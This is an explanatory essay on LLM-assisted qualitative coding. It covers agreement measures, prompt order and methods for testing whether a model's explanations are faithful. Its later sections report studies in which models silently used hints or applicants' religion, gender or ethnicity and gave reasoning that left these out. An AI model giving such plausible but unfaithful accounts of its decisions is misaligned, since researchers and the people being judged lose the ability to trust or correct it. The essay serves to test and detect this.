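# Asking Language Models to Explain Their Coding Decisions: Transparency, Faithfulness and Cross-Checking with Human Coders

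## What automated coding is and what an explanation is expected to add

In qualitative research, coding means assigning categories, called codes, to passages from texts such as interviews, posts, emails or news articles, so that a researcher can count the passages, compare them or find them again. In deductive coding, the researcher chooses the codes beforehand, from theory or earlier studies, and writes them into a codebook. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a codebook as guidelines for assigning the codes, often with definitions, instructions and examples. In inductive coding, the researcher reads the texts first and then names the categories that emerge. In automated coding, software assigns the codes, and increasingly that software is a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind services such as ChatGPT. Many researchers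 now also ask the model to justify each code it assigns.

*Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (Halpin, 2024) includes a short codebook about people with cognitive impairment that shows what a coder has to decide. Adaptive covers adjusting to a changing ability to function, for instance by using a calendar or an alarm for medication. Non-adaptive covers any instance where the patient does not adjust. In an invented passage, an interviewer asks a man with memory loss how he has adapted, and he answers: "My daughter keeps the calendar now. I look at it in the morning and do what it says." One coder will assign Adaptive because the man uses a calendar. Another may prefer Non-adaptive because the daughter has done the adjusting. Neither coder has misread the definitions, which don't settle this case.

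### The human safeguard

Research teams guard against this by having two people code the same material separately. In the procedure Halpin recommends, both coders apply one codebook to the same sample, and a third person, who did not code the sample, merges the results and calculates how far the coders agree. If agreement on a code falls below a threshold set in advance, the third person looks up the disputed passages, may ask the coders to explain their choices, and then rewrites the definition or retrains the coders. The team logs each change, with its date and reason, in an audit trail, and the coders try again.

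Two coders commonly code the same 10% to 25% or so of the data, according to *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*. The guide treats low agreement as a possible sign of unclear, missing or overlapping codes. In a typical example, *Modeling immersion pathways in XR-based cultural heritage IP narrative experiences*, an interview study of digital heritage experiences, two coders independently coded 5 of the 16 transcripts, discussed their disagreements item by item, clarified the distinctions between overlapping codes, and coded the rest with the revised codebook.

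Human coders explained their decisions long before language models were used for coding. They do so when two of them disagree, and the explanations are mainly useful for showing what the codebook left open. Halpin cites critics who point out that coders in these discussions trade concessions or give way to a senior colleague, and notes that published papers often cover the whole process in a single line.

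### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of intercoder agreement is the share of passages on which two coders made the same choice. Its weakness is that some matches would occur even if both were guessing. The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Negative values are possible. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether Adaptive applies to each.

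| | B: Adaptive | B: not Adaptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Adaptive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not Adaptive | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 20 + 60 = 80 of the 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder uses the code 30% of the time. Two people applying it at random at that rate would both assign it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both withhold it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

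Whether 0.52 is good enough depends on the standard used. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, it is "moderate" and the heritage study's 0.78 is "substantial". McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate, and some of the guidelines Halpin collects set the minimum at 0.8.

Percent agreement can be misleadingly high for rare codes. If two coders each assign a code to 7 passages in 100 and coincide on 2 of them, they still agree on 90 passages, including 88 to which neither assigned the code, but kappa is only about 0.23. McHugh describes a laboratory comparison of human and automated inspection in which agreement was 94.2% and kappa 0.555, and advises researchers to report both figures. Neither figure measures correctness, because two people, or a person and a model, can agree perfectly while sharing the same misunderstanding of Adaptive. Studies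 that score a model against human codes treat those codes as correct by convention.

### How software came to need explanations

Early automated coding needed no explanations. In the computer-assisted content analysis that researchers proposed in the 1960s, the analyst drew up a dictionary of terms for each category and the program searched for them. Anyone could see that a document had received its code because it contained one of the terms. Chew and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method, but they also give an example in which it was completely transparent and still wrong. A standard dictionary listed "crude" as a negative word, so the method counted mentions of crude oil in oil companies' filings as negative.

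Supervised machine learning, which infers its rules from examples that people have already coded, improved on dictionary-based coding but was less transparent. Language models improve on it further, since they can code from a written codebook with few or no examples. They are also even less transparent, because nobody can tell from the program why a given passage got its code.

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation. For coding, the initial text consists of the codebook, the passage and an instruction. If the instruction asks for the code first, the model writes a code such as "Adaptive" and then continues with something like "The patient consults a calendar, which the codebook lists as an example." The same process produces the explanation, with the code now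 part of the text that the model is continuing. The explanation may describe the computation that led to "Adaptive", but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it does.

Explanations of this kind take very little work to produce. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check 3,149 messages from the Apache Software Foundation against six codes, one code at a time, with a brief rationale for every label. This produced 18,894 rationales, while the two human experts coded a comparison set of 120 emails.

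### Three meanings of transparency

Researchers who ask for explanations usually say they want transparency. The word can mean at least three things, and explanations provide some of them much better than others.

One thing an explanation is expected to add is a record that other people can inspect, which qualitative researchers have long valued. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) lists written justifications, intermediate steps and openings for human review among the traditional marks of a transparent analysis. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, built a spreadsheet tool around this idea. It sends each document or segment to the model separately and stores the prompt, input and output side by side. They tried it with GPT-5.2 on 23 interview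 transcripts from an earlier study of data curation. Two runs agreed perfectly on whether each of three codes was present in a transcript. However, the model counted 40 or 41 mentions of a code about consent procedures, while the original study's codebook gave 28 for a slightly larger set of interviews. Because the tool had kept the quoted passages behind every count, a researcher could read the extra ones and judge whether the model had overcounted or the original coders had missed something. This makes the results easier to check than a chatbot's summary of all the interviews at once, and the check doesn't depend on assumptions about what went on inside the model.

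Transparency can also mean giving reasons that a reader can check against the passage and the codebook. For example, a reader can see whether the man mentioned a calendar and whether the codebook lists calendars under Adaptive. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), experts compared a model's written justifications with those of human annotators on five interview segments and rated the model's as more interpretable. The sample is small, but the result is easy to believe because these models are best at producing fluent, orderly prose. The ratings reflect how well the justifications read and how easily experts could follow them, since the experts had no way to see how the codes were produced.

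In the most demanding sense, an explanation is a true account of what caused the code. Writers can easily shift to this sense from the other two. Lu and colleagues, for example, describe a second trial in which the model graded school essays, and write that a reviewer can inspect the score and also "the reasoning that produced it". The spreadsheet holds a justification that the model generated along with the score, and this justification may or may not be the reasoning that produced the score.

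The example of the man with the calendar shows how the first two can be present without the third. Suppose the model assigned Adaptive because the interviewer's question contained the word "adapted", and would have chosen Non-adaptive had the interviewer asked how things were at home. The record is complete, because the spreadsheet has the prompt, the passage, the code and the explanation about the calendar. A reader who checked the explanation would also find it plausible, because the man uses a calendar and the codebook mentions calendars. Yet the explanation omits the interviewer's wording, which determined the code. If one interviewer on the project habitually asks about adapting and another doesn't, their patients will seem to cope differently, and a researcher could read every explanation in the file without finding out why.

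Human coders, too, can give reasons that miss the real cause of their judgements. Lu and colleagues concede that human coding is not fully transparent, and they attribute its accountability to the procedures around it, such as shared codebooks, comparison and documented disagreement. I don't think human coders have special insight into their own minds, but two people with different habits will sometimes disagree about the man and his calendar, while a single model applies the same tendencies to all 18,894 decisions.

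### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms for this gap come from research on explaining machine-learning systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The calendar explanation is plausible but, on the supposition above, unfaithful. "The question contained the word 'adapted'" would be faithful but would convince nobody that the code was right, which is why a researcher would want to hear it.

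*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports a clear instance of an unfaithful explanation outside coding. Researchers examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do them by whatever means worked. The same could hold for coding, since training text contains many examples of people justifying their readings of other people's words. However, Anthropic also found that the model's written steps matched its internal ones when it calculated a square root, and the research method captures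 only a fraction of what the model computes. The findings are therefore a reason to test whether explanations are faithful, but they do not show that explanations are unfaithful in general.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. Readers judge its plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against human reference answers, because a faithful explanation of a wrong code should look wrong.

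Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. An explanation can therefore help users catch errors and still misdescribe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies, so it is more practical to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model, task and kind of input.

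### What researchers hoped for

The demand for explanations is broad. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) reviewed 118 papers on automated qualitative coding and drew four design goals from them. The first is to "provide reasons and evidence for how codes are assigned", for which they cite 57 works. They report that users want to understand why codes are assigned. Users could be asking for good reasons for a code or for what caused the model to assign it. Kim and Mitchell's own system instructs the model to justify its codes, which directly addresses only the request for reasons.

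Lin and Zhang (2025) argue in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* that written reasoning steps make coding decisions more transparent and give human evaluators something to cross-check, though they warn that the steps may be hallucinated or merely conform to the prompt. Two years earlier, Chew and colleagues were more cautious. They asked GPT-3.5 for a reason with every code, but treated the reasons "primarily as an aid for human reviewers" because it was not well understood how far such reasons reflect how a model makes its coding decisions.

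## Asking for the explanation and what the request changes

A researcher who wants an explanation with every code has to decide whether the model should write it before or after the code. Most language models generate each word based on the text before it, so an explanation can influence the code only if it comes first.

### Code first or explanation first

Let x stand for everything in the prompt (codebook, instruction and passage), y for the code and e for the explanation. P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes code y after reading x. A code-first prompt produces a given answer with probability

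P(y | x) × P(e | x, y)

and an explanation-first prompt produces it with probability

P(e | x) × P(y | x, e).

In the first product, the factor for the code doesn't contain e, because the model hasn't written the explanation yet. In the second, the code depends on both x and e.

Suppose a model assigns Adaptive to the passage about the man with the calendar with probability 0.60 when it writes the code first. When it has to explain first, it begins with the man's use of the calendar 70% of the time, and then assigns Adaptive with probability 0.95. The other 30% of the time it begins with the daughter, who keeps the calendar, and then assigns Adaptive with probability 0.10. The overall probability of Adaptive is now 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, which is 9.5 percentage points higher for the same passage and codebook. The code also now depends largely on which detail the explanation mentions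 first.

When the model writes its explanation first, the explanation can influence the code but doesn't necessarily do so. The model may in effect settle on Adaptive while processing the passage and then write an explanation that leads to that code, in which case a different explanation would have led to the same code. When the model writes the code first, the written explanation can't have been a step towards it. The explanation may still be accurate, since whatever the model computed from the passage may shape both texts.

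Asking for the explanation before the code makes the model's word probabilities useless for finding doubtful codes. Some services report how probable each word was when the model wrote it, and Lin and Zhang recommend using these figures to identify such codes. When they asked GPT-4 only for a yes or no on whether police were at a protest, 137 articles got an answer with a probability below 95%, and they suggest a closer look at such cases. Thieffry and Martinc (2026) point out in *Assessing Readability with LLMs* that when the explanation comes first, it has already committed the model to a rating by the time the model writes the score, so practically all the probability falls on one value.

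The two formulas apply to models that write from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) deals with diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes. In these models, the printed order may differ from the order of the reasoning.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a further text, the reasoning trace t, before its answer. With a code-first prompt, the whole output has probability

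P(t | x) × P(y | x, t) × P(e | x, t, y).

The trace can influence the code, but the explanation still cannot. The explanation may repeat or shorten the trace, or give a tidier argument that the trace does not contain.

Users of the large commercial models generally do not see the full trace. In 2024, OpenAI withheld the raw trace of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed a summary instead. Anthropic and Google switched to summaries in 2025. These summaries are also generated text and can leave things out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually show the whole trace. Since these arrangements change, a research team should record whether the text it has saved is a trace, a summary of one, or an explanation that the model wrote after assigning the code.

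### A step-by-step prompt that asks for the answer first

Lin and Zhang's study of protest coding shows how easily the order of answer and reasoning can escape notice. They had GPT-4 code New York Times articles and compared the results with human codes from an existing protest database. In one example, the model had to decide whether an article discussed the peace movement. The prompt included "Let us think step by step", a standard phrase for chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. But the prompt then asked for the numeric answer first and the step-by-step reasoning second. GPT-4 followed this format, writing a 1 for yes and then mentioning eleven arrests, red ink thrown into a White House fountain, and the name of an antiwar group.

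Lin and Zhang write that these steps detail how GPT-4 evaluated the article, which supports their claim that such output makes coding more transparent. But GPT-4 wrote the 1 before the first step, so the steps cannot have led to it. This undercuts the claim if transparency means showing how GPT-4 chose the code, though the steps still give readers reasons to check against the article.

The authors checked the reasons in the output for 100 articles and found GPT-4's reasoning factually correct in every case, which shows that it drew on material in the articles. The much smaller Llama 3 8B made errors, and two of them show the effect of giving the code before the explanation. Asked whether police were present at an event, Llama answered yes, cited a sentence about departments that would have to undergo a review of their recruiting, and then added that the article did not explicitly place police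 at the event. If the explanation had come first, this point could have changed the answer. In the other case, an article about a politician's swearing-in, Llama inferred that police would probably attend such an occasion and ended with "which is why my answer is 1-Yes", although it had given that answer before any of the reasoning.

The step-by-step prompt did little to improve accuracy, which rose from 0.84 to 0.85 on police presence but fell from 0.499 to 0.484 on protest size (six categories) and from 0.548 to 0.409 on the protesters' activities. Another prompt, which had three imaginary experts reason in turn before any answer, scored 0.82, 0.461 and 0.564 on the same tasks. We can't tell from this comparison whether the answer-first format caused the step-by-step prompt's poor results. The expert prompt differs in much more than the order of reasoning and answer, and the published step-by-step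 prompt for protest size specifies only a numeric answer, without saying where the reasoning should go.

### Two early experiments

In *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed more closely with reference codes when it was asked to justify each decision before making it. The model coded newspaper passages about the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois, using nine codes for how the press portrayed him. The prompt assigned it a role and defined the codes. On 111 passages, mean kappa rose from 0.59 without an explanation to 0.68 with one when each prompt contained one code, and from 0.46 to 0.60 when it contained the whole codebook.

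| Code | Passages with the code | One code per prompt | Whole codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 27 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.42 → 0.59 |
| Activist | 23 | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| Monumental Memorialization | 13 | 0.91 → 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| Mention of Scholarly Work | 24 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Social/Political Advocacy | 51 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Coalition Building | 9 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.13 → 0.43 |
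| Out of the Mouth of Academics | 30 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Out of the Mouth of Activists | 11 | 0.09 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.34 |
| Collective Synecdoche | 26 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

The benefit varied by code and by model. With one code per prompt, kappa changed by no more than 0.02 for three of the nine codes, which Dunivin counts as no difference, and for one of those three (Out of the Mouth of Academics) it fell. With the whole codebook in the prompt, kappa for Social/Political Advocacy did not change. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, gained only 0.05 on average, and its kappa for Mention of Scholarly Work fell from 0.39 to 0.33.

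Several of the largest gains are on rare codes. Coalition Building applies to only nine passages, so a few different decisions change its kappa a lot. The comparison may also favour the prompt that asks for explanations, because Dunivin had revised the code definitions with the help of GPT's explanations and then used the same definitions in both prompts.

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, ran a much larger experiment and got less consistent results. They collected 362,928 annotations from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B on four tasks: whether a comment is toxic, how positive a film review is, what stance a tweet takes towards a rumour, and how a headline frames a story about guns. Half of the prompt versions asked for an explanation. Asking for one often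 improved compliance, meaning that the answer contained a usable label. Falcon's compliance on rumour stance rose from 34% to 55%, and PaLM 2's on sentiment rose from 78% to 92%.

The request also changed which labels the models chose. ChatGPT marked 19.7% of the film reviews as neutral without an explanation and 54.4% with one, a rise of almost 35 percentage points. Human annotators had marked 17.6% as neutral, so the request took ChatGPT away from the reference codes. Falcon went from calling 78% of comments toxic to calling 92% toxic, when the human figure was 17%. Accuracy, again without and then with an explanation, moved in both directions:

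| Task | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 71.3% → 71.2% | 82.7% → 81.1% | 32.3% → 23.2% |
| Sentiment | 46.1% → 36.2% | 50.3% → 55.7% | 23.0% → 34.1% |
| Rumour stance | 59.6% → 63.7% | 62.6% → 60.0% | 7.4% → 7.3% |
| News frames | 67.0% → 54.9% | 56.3% → 68.0% | 31.2% → 41.9% |

The same request lowered ChatGPT's score on news frames by twelve points and raised PaLM 2's by almost as many. PaLM 2's gain deserves little weight, because Atreja and colleagues scored only compliant answers and PaLM 2 complied on about a fifth of the headlines.

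Most of the prompts that request an explanation ask for the label on the first line and the explanation on the second, so in those cases the text of the explanation cannot have shifted the label. But the prompt x still differs, because one version requests an explanation and the other forbids it, and either instruction can change P(y | x). Some of the longer explaining prompts tell the model to respond only with a yes or a no and then ask it to explain. Atreja and colleagues call the reasons for the shifts unclear. Their result also complicates Dunivin's, since an explanation-first prompt adds both a request and text before the code, and either could have raised kappa. A researcher could separate the two effects by running three prompts on the same passages: no explanation, code first and explanation first.

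### Newer models

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the original GPT-4 are now several generations old, and some of what these experiments found, most clearly about compliance, has little practical use today. Current software can restrict a model's output so that only a permitted label can appear where the code goes. Thieffry and Martinc did this, which prevented malformed labels, but a model could still reach its output limit before giving a label. That happened in about 1% of cases in their main experiment, nearly always when the model reasoned first, and in 19% of cases when they ran their best configuration, a reasoning model, on one complete collection. Harder texts were slightly more likely to go without a label, so excluding unlabelled texts would bias a study a little.

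Their main experiment is the most direct recent test of what an explanation adds. Five open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 assigned texts to reading levels, such as school grades, using written definitions of each level. This is close to coding, except that the levels have an order, so the authors used a weighted kappa that penalises distant misses more than near ones. Four of the models could also answer directly, which made a comparison possible:

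| Procedure | Average change in weighted kappa against a direct answer |
|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning before the score | +0.186 |
| Explanation requested by the prompt, before the score | −0.027 |
| Separate request for an analysis, then a request for the score | −0.045 |

These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that prompted explanations also bring an improvement. But the loss of 0.027 is too small to take seriously. When the authors ran one configuration twice with different hardware and length settings, 11.3% of the levels changed, even with random sampling turned off. A larger reservation is that the first two rows come from different models, two with a reasoning mode and two without, so some of the contrast may reflect the models themselves. Still, built-in reasoning helped on all four collections of texts, while a prompted explanation lowered weighted kappa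 on three.

Reasoning also seemed to help in a test closer to ordinary qualitative coding. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 models code 150 invented refugee statements about needs that aid had not met. They measured agreement with expert coders using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa. Several models coded about as reliably as experienced human coders, especially with structured prompts and reasoning turned on. KoboToolbox, the organisation behind the study, builds AI-assisted coding into its own software. Its researchers generated the statements with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not apply to real interviews.

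Recent evidence on prompted explanations is still mixed. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought prompts were associated with better agreement on several measures, but with no improvement on a theme called Covariance. The clearest change for that theme came from sampling ten answers per item and using their consensus.

On this evidence, a team that wants better codes should try a reasoning model before asking for explanations, though it may still want explanations for the record. Thieffry and Martinc did not ask their reasoning models for explanations, so their results don't show whether the request still changes the codes when a reasoning trace comes first. A team can test this by having the model code its reference passages with and without the request.

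### A different measuring instrument

Even small changes in wording can affect accuracy. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of one instruction with the same meaning and had GPT-4o mini sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for. Accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808. The best version told the model to examine the meaning of the question, and the worst asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Accuracy varied much less on a fact-checking task. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, found with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that adding definitions, notes and examples usually raised accuracy but sometimes lowered it, and that the number of texts in one prompt also made a difference. They advise validating each coding task separately. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may be steadier,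 but a researcher would have to test a particular codebook to find out.

Liu therefore treats the prompt as part of the measuring instrument. On that view, asking a model to explain its codes makes it a different instrument, and a kappa obtained without the request is little evidence of how well the model codes with it, or vice versa. The team has to validate the model with the prompt it will actually use, including the request for an explanation, the order, the output format and the reasoning setting.

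Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, describe dividing the passages that have reference codes into three parts: 10–20% for developing prompts, 40–60% for choosing among a fixed set of candidates, and the remaining 20–30% for testing the winner once, with no changes afterwards. Without the final test, the reported agreement will tend to be too high, because the winning prompt probably owes some of its lead to the particular passages used to choose it.

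Teams can easily break this rule without noticing. Suppose a team develops its codebook with explanations switched on, reports a kappa of 0.75, and then drops the explanations for the remaining 20,000 passages because generated text is expensive. The team measured that kappa with a different prompt from the one it used on those passages. Switching in the middle of a project is worse. If the team starts requesting explanations with the reviews from 2020, a jump in neutral reviews that year could come entirely from the change in prompt.

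If a team codes everything without explanations and reruns a sample with them when a journal reviewer asks for reasons, some passages will get different codes, and the explanations will justify those new codes. A team that wants to keep its validated codes can instead give the model each passage with its existing code and ask for a justification in a separate request. The codes don't change, and it is clear that the model wrote the explanations afterwards.

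### Output formats and quotations

An output format can unintentionally put the code before the explanation. Fang and colleagues recommend step-by-step reasoning before the final label on complex tasks. In their first example, a model assesses how specific a student's study goal is by going through the conversation in five points, then gives a score of 1. They then introduce structured output, which forces the answer into named fields, but their format lists the score before the reasoning. Structured-output software usually has the model fill in fields in the order listed, so the model now gives the score first. Researchers who want the explanation to be able to affect the code should put the explanation field first and check the order in the raw output.

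A format can also require evidence that software can check, and the most useful kind is a verbatim quotation from the passage. A program evens out differences in spacing and quotation marks, searches the passage for the quoted words, and flags every explanation whose quotation it cannot find. This takes seconds for thousands of passages and catches invented or altered wording. The same check works for the codebook if the model has to quote the rule it applied.

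A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the text. Llama's sentence about departments and recruiting would pass, although it has no bearing on whether police attended the event. A relevant quotation can also be one-sided. For the man with the calendar, "I look at it in the morning and do what it says" matches exactly and supports Adaptive, but it leaves out the daughter, who is the reason to hesitate over that code. Asking for a second quotation, the strongest one against the code, gives the reader a better chance of noticing this. A program that searches the whole transcript will also accept the interviewer's words as evidence about the patient unless someone has marked who is speaking.

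A match also does not show that the quoted sentence influenced the code, even when the quotation comes first. The model may have assigned Adaptive because of the interviewer's question, and might have done so without the sentence about the morning. To find out, a researcher has to change the passage and have the model code it again.

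## Testing whether the explanation leaves out what moved the code

A team can test an explanation by changing the passage and having the model code it again. The team can add or change a feature that should not affect the code, such as the speaker's party, gender or dialect, which can reveal a cause that the explanation omits. To check the causes that the explanation gives, the team can delete the words it cites, or ask the model for the smallest edit that would change the code and then make that edit.

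The added-feature test goes back to Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman's *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority or giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically influenced the answers but were never mentioned in the written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues also used questions about social stereotypes, which are closer to coding because the model draws a conclusion from a short text about people. On these questions, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning frequently justified a stereotyped answer without naming the feature that had influenced it.

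### Adding a feature: an invented example

Suppose a team is coding interviews with people who have memory loss and wants to know whether the patient's gender affects the model's choice between Adaptive and Non-adaptive. The team picks 200 passages that don't reveal the patient's gender and makes two copies of each, adding "The patient is a man" to one and "The patient is a woman" to the other. The model codes every copy in a separate session, using the study's prompt. The two copies get different codes for 30 passages. In 6 of those, an explanation gives the patient's gender as a reason, so the mention rate seems to be 6/30, or 20%.

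However, models sometimes change a code even when the passage is the same. To find out how often, the team codes one set of copies again, and 8 of the 200 codes change. That leaves about 30 − 8 = 22 changes due to gender, so the mention rate is closer to 6/22, or 27%.

The correction assumes that chance changes as many codes between the two copies as between two identical runs, and only in passages where gender makes no difference. It also assumes that all six explanations are for changes caused by gender. If one of them is for a chance change, the rate is 5/22, or 23%. Chance and gender may also affect the same borderline passages, in which case gender contributes to more than 22 changes and the rate falls towards 20%. Sampling error adds more uncertainty than these assumptions do. Even if exactly 22 changes were due to gender, a 95% confidence interval for the mention rate would run from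 about 13% to 48%.

The direction of the changes also matters, because chance should move codes both ways about equally. Suppose that in 24 of the 30 passages the man gets Adaptive and the woman Non-adaptive, and in the other 6 the reverse happens. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose codes differ, gives (24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8. A value that large would occur by chance in about one test in a thousand. The net shift is 18 passages in 200, so the model assigns Adaptive to women 9 percentage points less often than to men for the same words.

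*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure using the same test, and its rules for what counts as a mention are useful for coding teams. An explanation that only repeats that the patient is a woman doesn't count, because it doesn't use her gender as a reason. Even with a written definition, two of the paper's authors reached a kappa of only 0.74 when judging mentions, and the model that did the checking in the experiments matched the human consensus on 84% of a sample. A team that delegates this step to a model should therefore check some explanations by hand. Simple word searches are worse because they can also pick up negative mentions, as *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns.

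The team should change one feature at a time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited the person's occupation. The prediction reversed when the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced. The explanation had mentioned neither feature, so it was incomplete, but because both changed at once, we can't tell which made the difference. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) describes a way to examine many features. Another model rewrites the input one concept at a time, and a statistical model compares the concepts that affected the answers with those the explanations imply mattered. On a task about social bias, this method found explanations that hid the bias.

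### Hints that models used and did not mention

In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by inserting hints into multiple-choice questions. A hint might be a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or made-up metadata containing the answer. For the cases in which a model had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. The trace did in 25% of these cases for Claude and 39% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

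These quizzes are very different from coding. A hint practically gives the model the answer, whereas a speaker's party or gender only makes one answer seem more likely. Anthropic calls its own scenarios somewhat contrived and notes that the models could answer the questions without much reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it relied on.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found higher acknowledgement rates, which varied widely between models. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, or 82.6% when the same traces were classified by a second method. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure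 for the same model. Young attributes the gap partly to the 2026 test's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement, so R1's rate depends partly on how it is tested.

How often models acknowledged a hint in their traces also depended on the kind of hint: 79.4% of the time for a leaked answer key, 53.9% for an expert's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so some of the switches may have been chance. Chance switches would lower the 35.5% figure most, because models switched to the supposed earlier answer in only 650 of about 6,000 runs. The low rates for social cues are a bad sign for coding, since a speaker's identity is a social cue and often a much less explicit one.

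Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords, and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young's conclusion that models suppress the acknowledgement goes too far, because the prompt asked them only to select an answer, and a short answer has little room for reasons. The result is still a good reason to save the trace where the team has access to it.

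It may also help to ask about the feature directly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) tested 11 models on more than 9,000 cases and found that the models almost never mentioned a hint in the question unprompted, but acknowledged noticing it when asked. A model can notice a hint without using it, though, and a leading question makes a yes more likely. A team that asks "Did the patient's gender affect your code?" should therefore ask it about the unchanged passages too. If the model answers yes just as often there, its answers don't help show whether gender affected the code.

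### Decisions about people and real coding tasks

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues studied decisions about documents instead of quiz answers. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, decided on job applications, loans and student admissions, giving their reasoning each time. Another model proposed features that might affect the decisions and, for each feature, wrote one version of each document with it and one without. Arcuschin and colleagues reported a feature when it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

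Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed it. Someone who read either explanation alone would have found nothing wrong with it. Across 2,500 applications, members of minority religions had an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions.

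Most of the reported shifts were between about 2 and 6 points, and those for gender and ethnicity favoured women and minority applicants. In hiring, the models did discuss several features that influenced them, such as how near the applicant lived. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic features far more than the others did, although it sometimes added that they were irrelevant. The task resembles coding in that a model reads a document, chooses between two categories and gives reasons. But judging whether a person deserves a loan leaves more room for preferences than judging whether a passage mentions a calendar.

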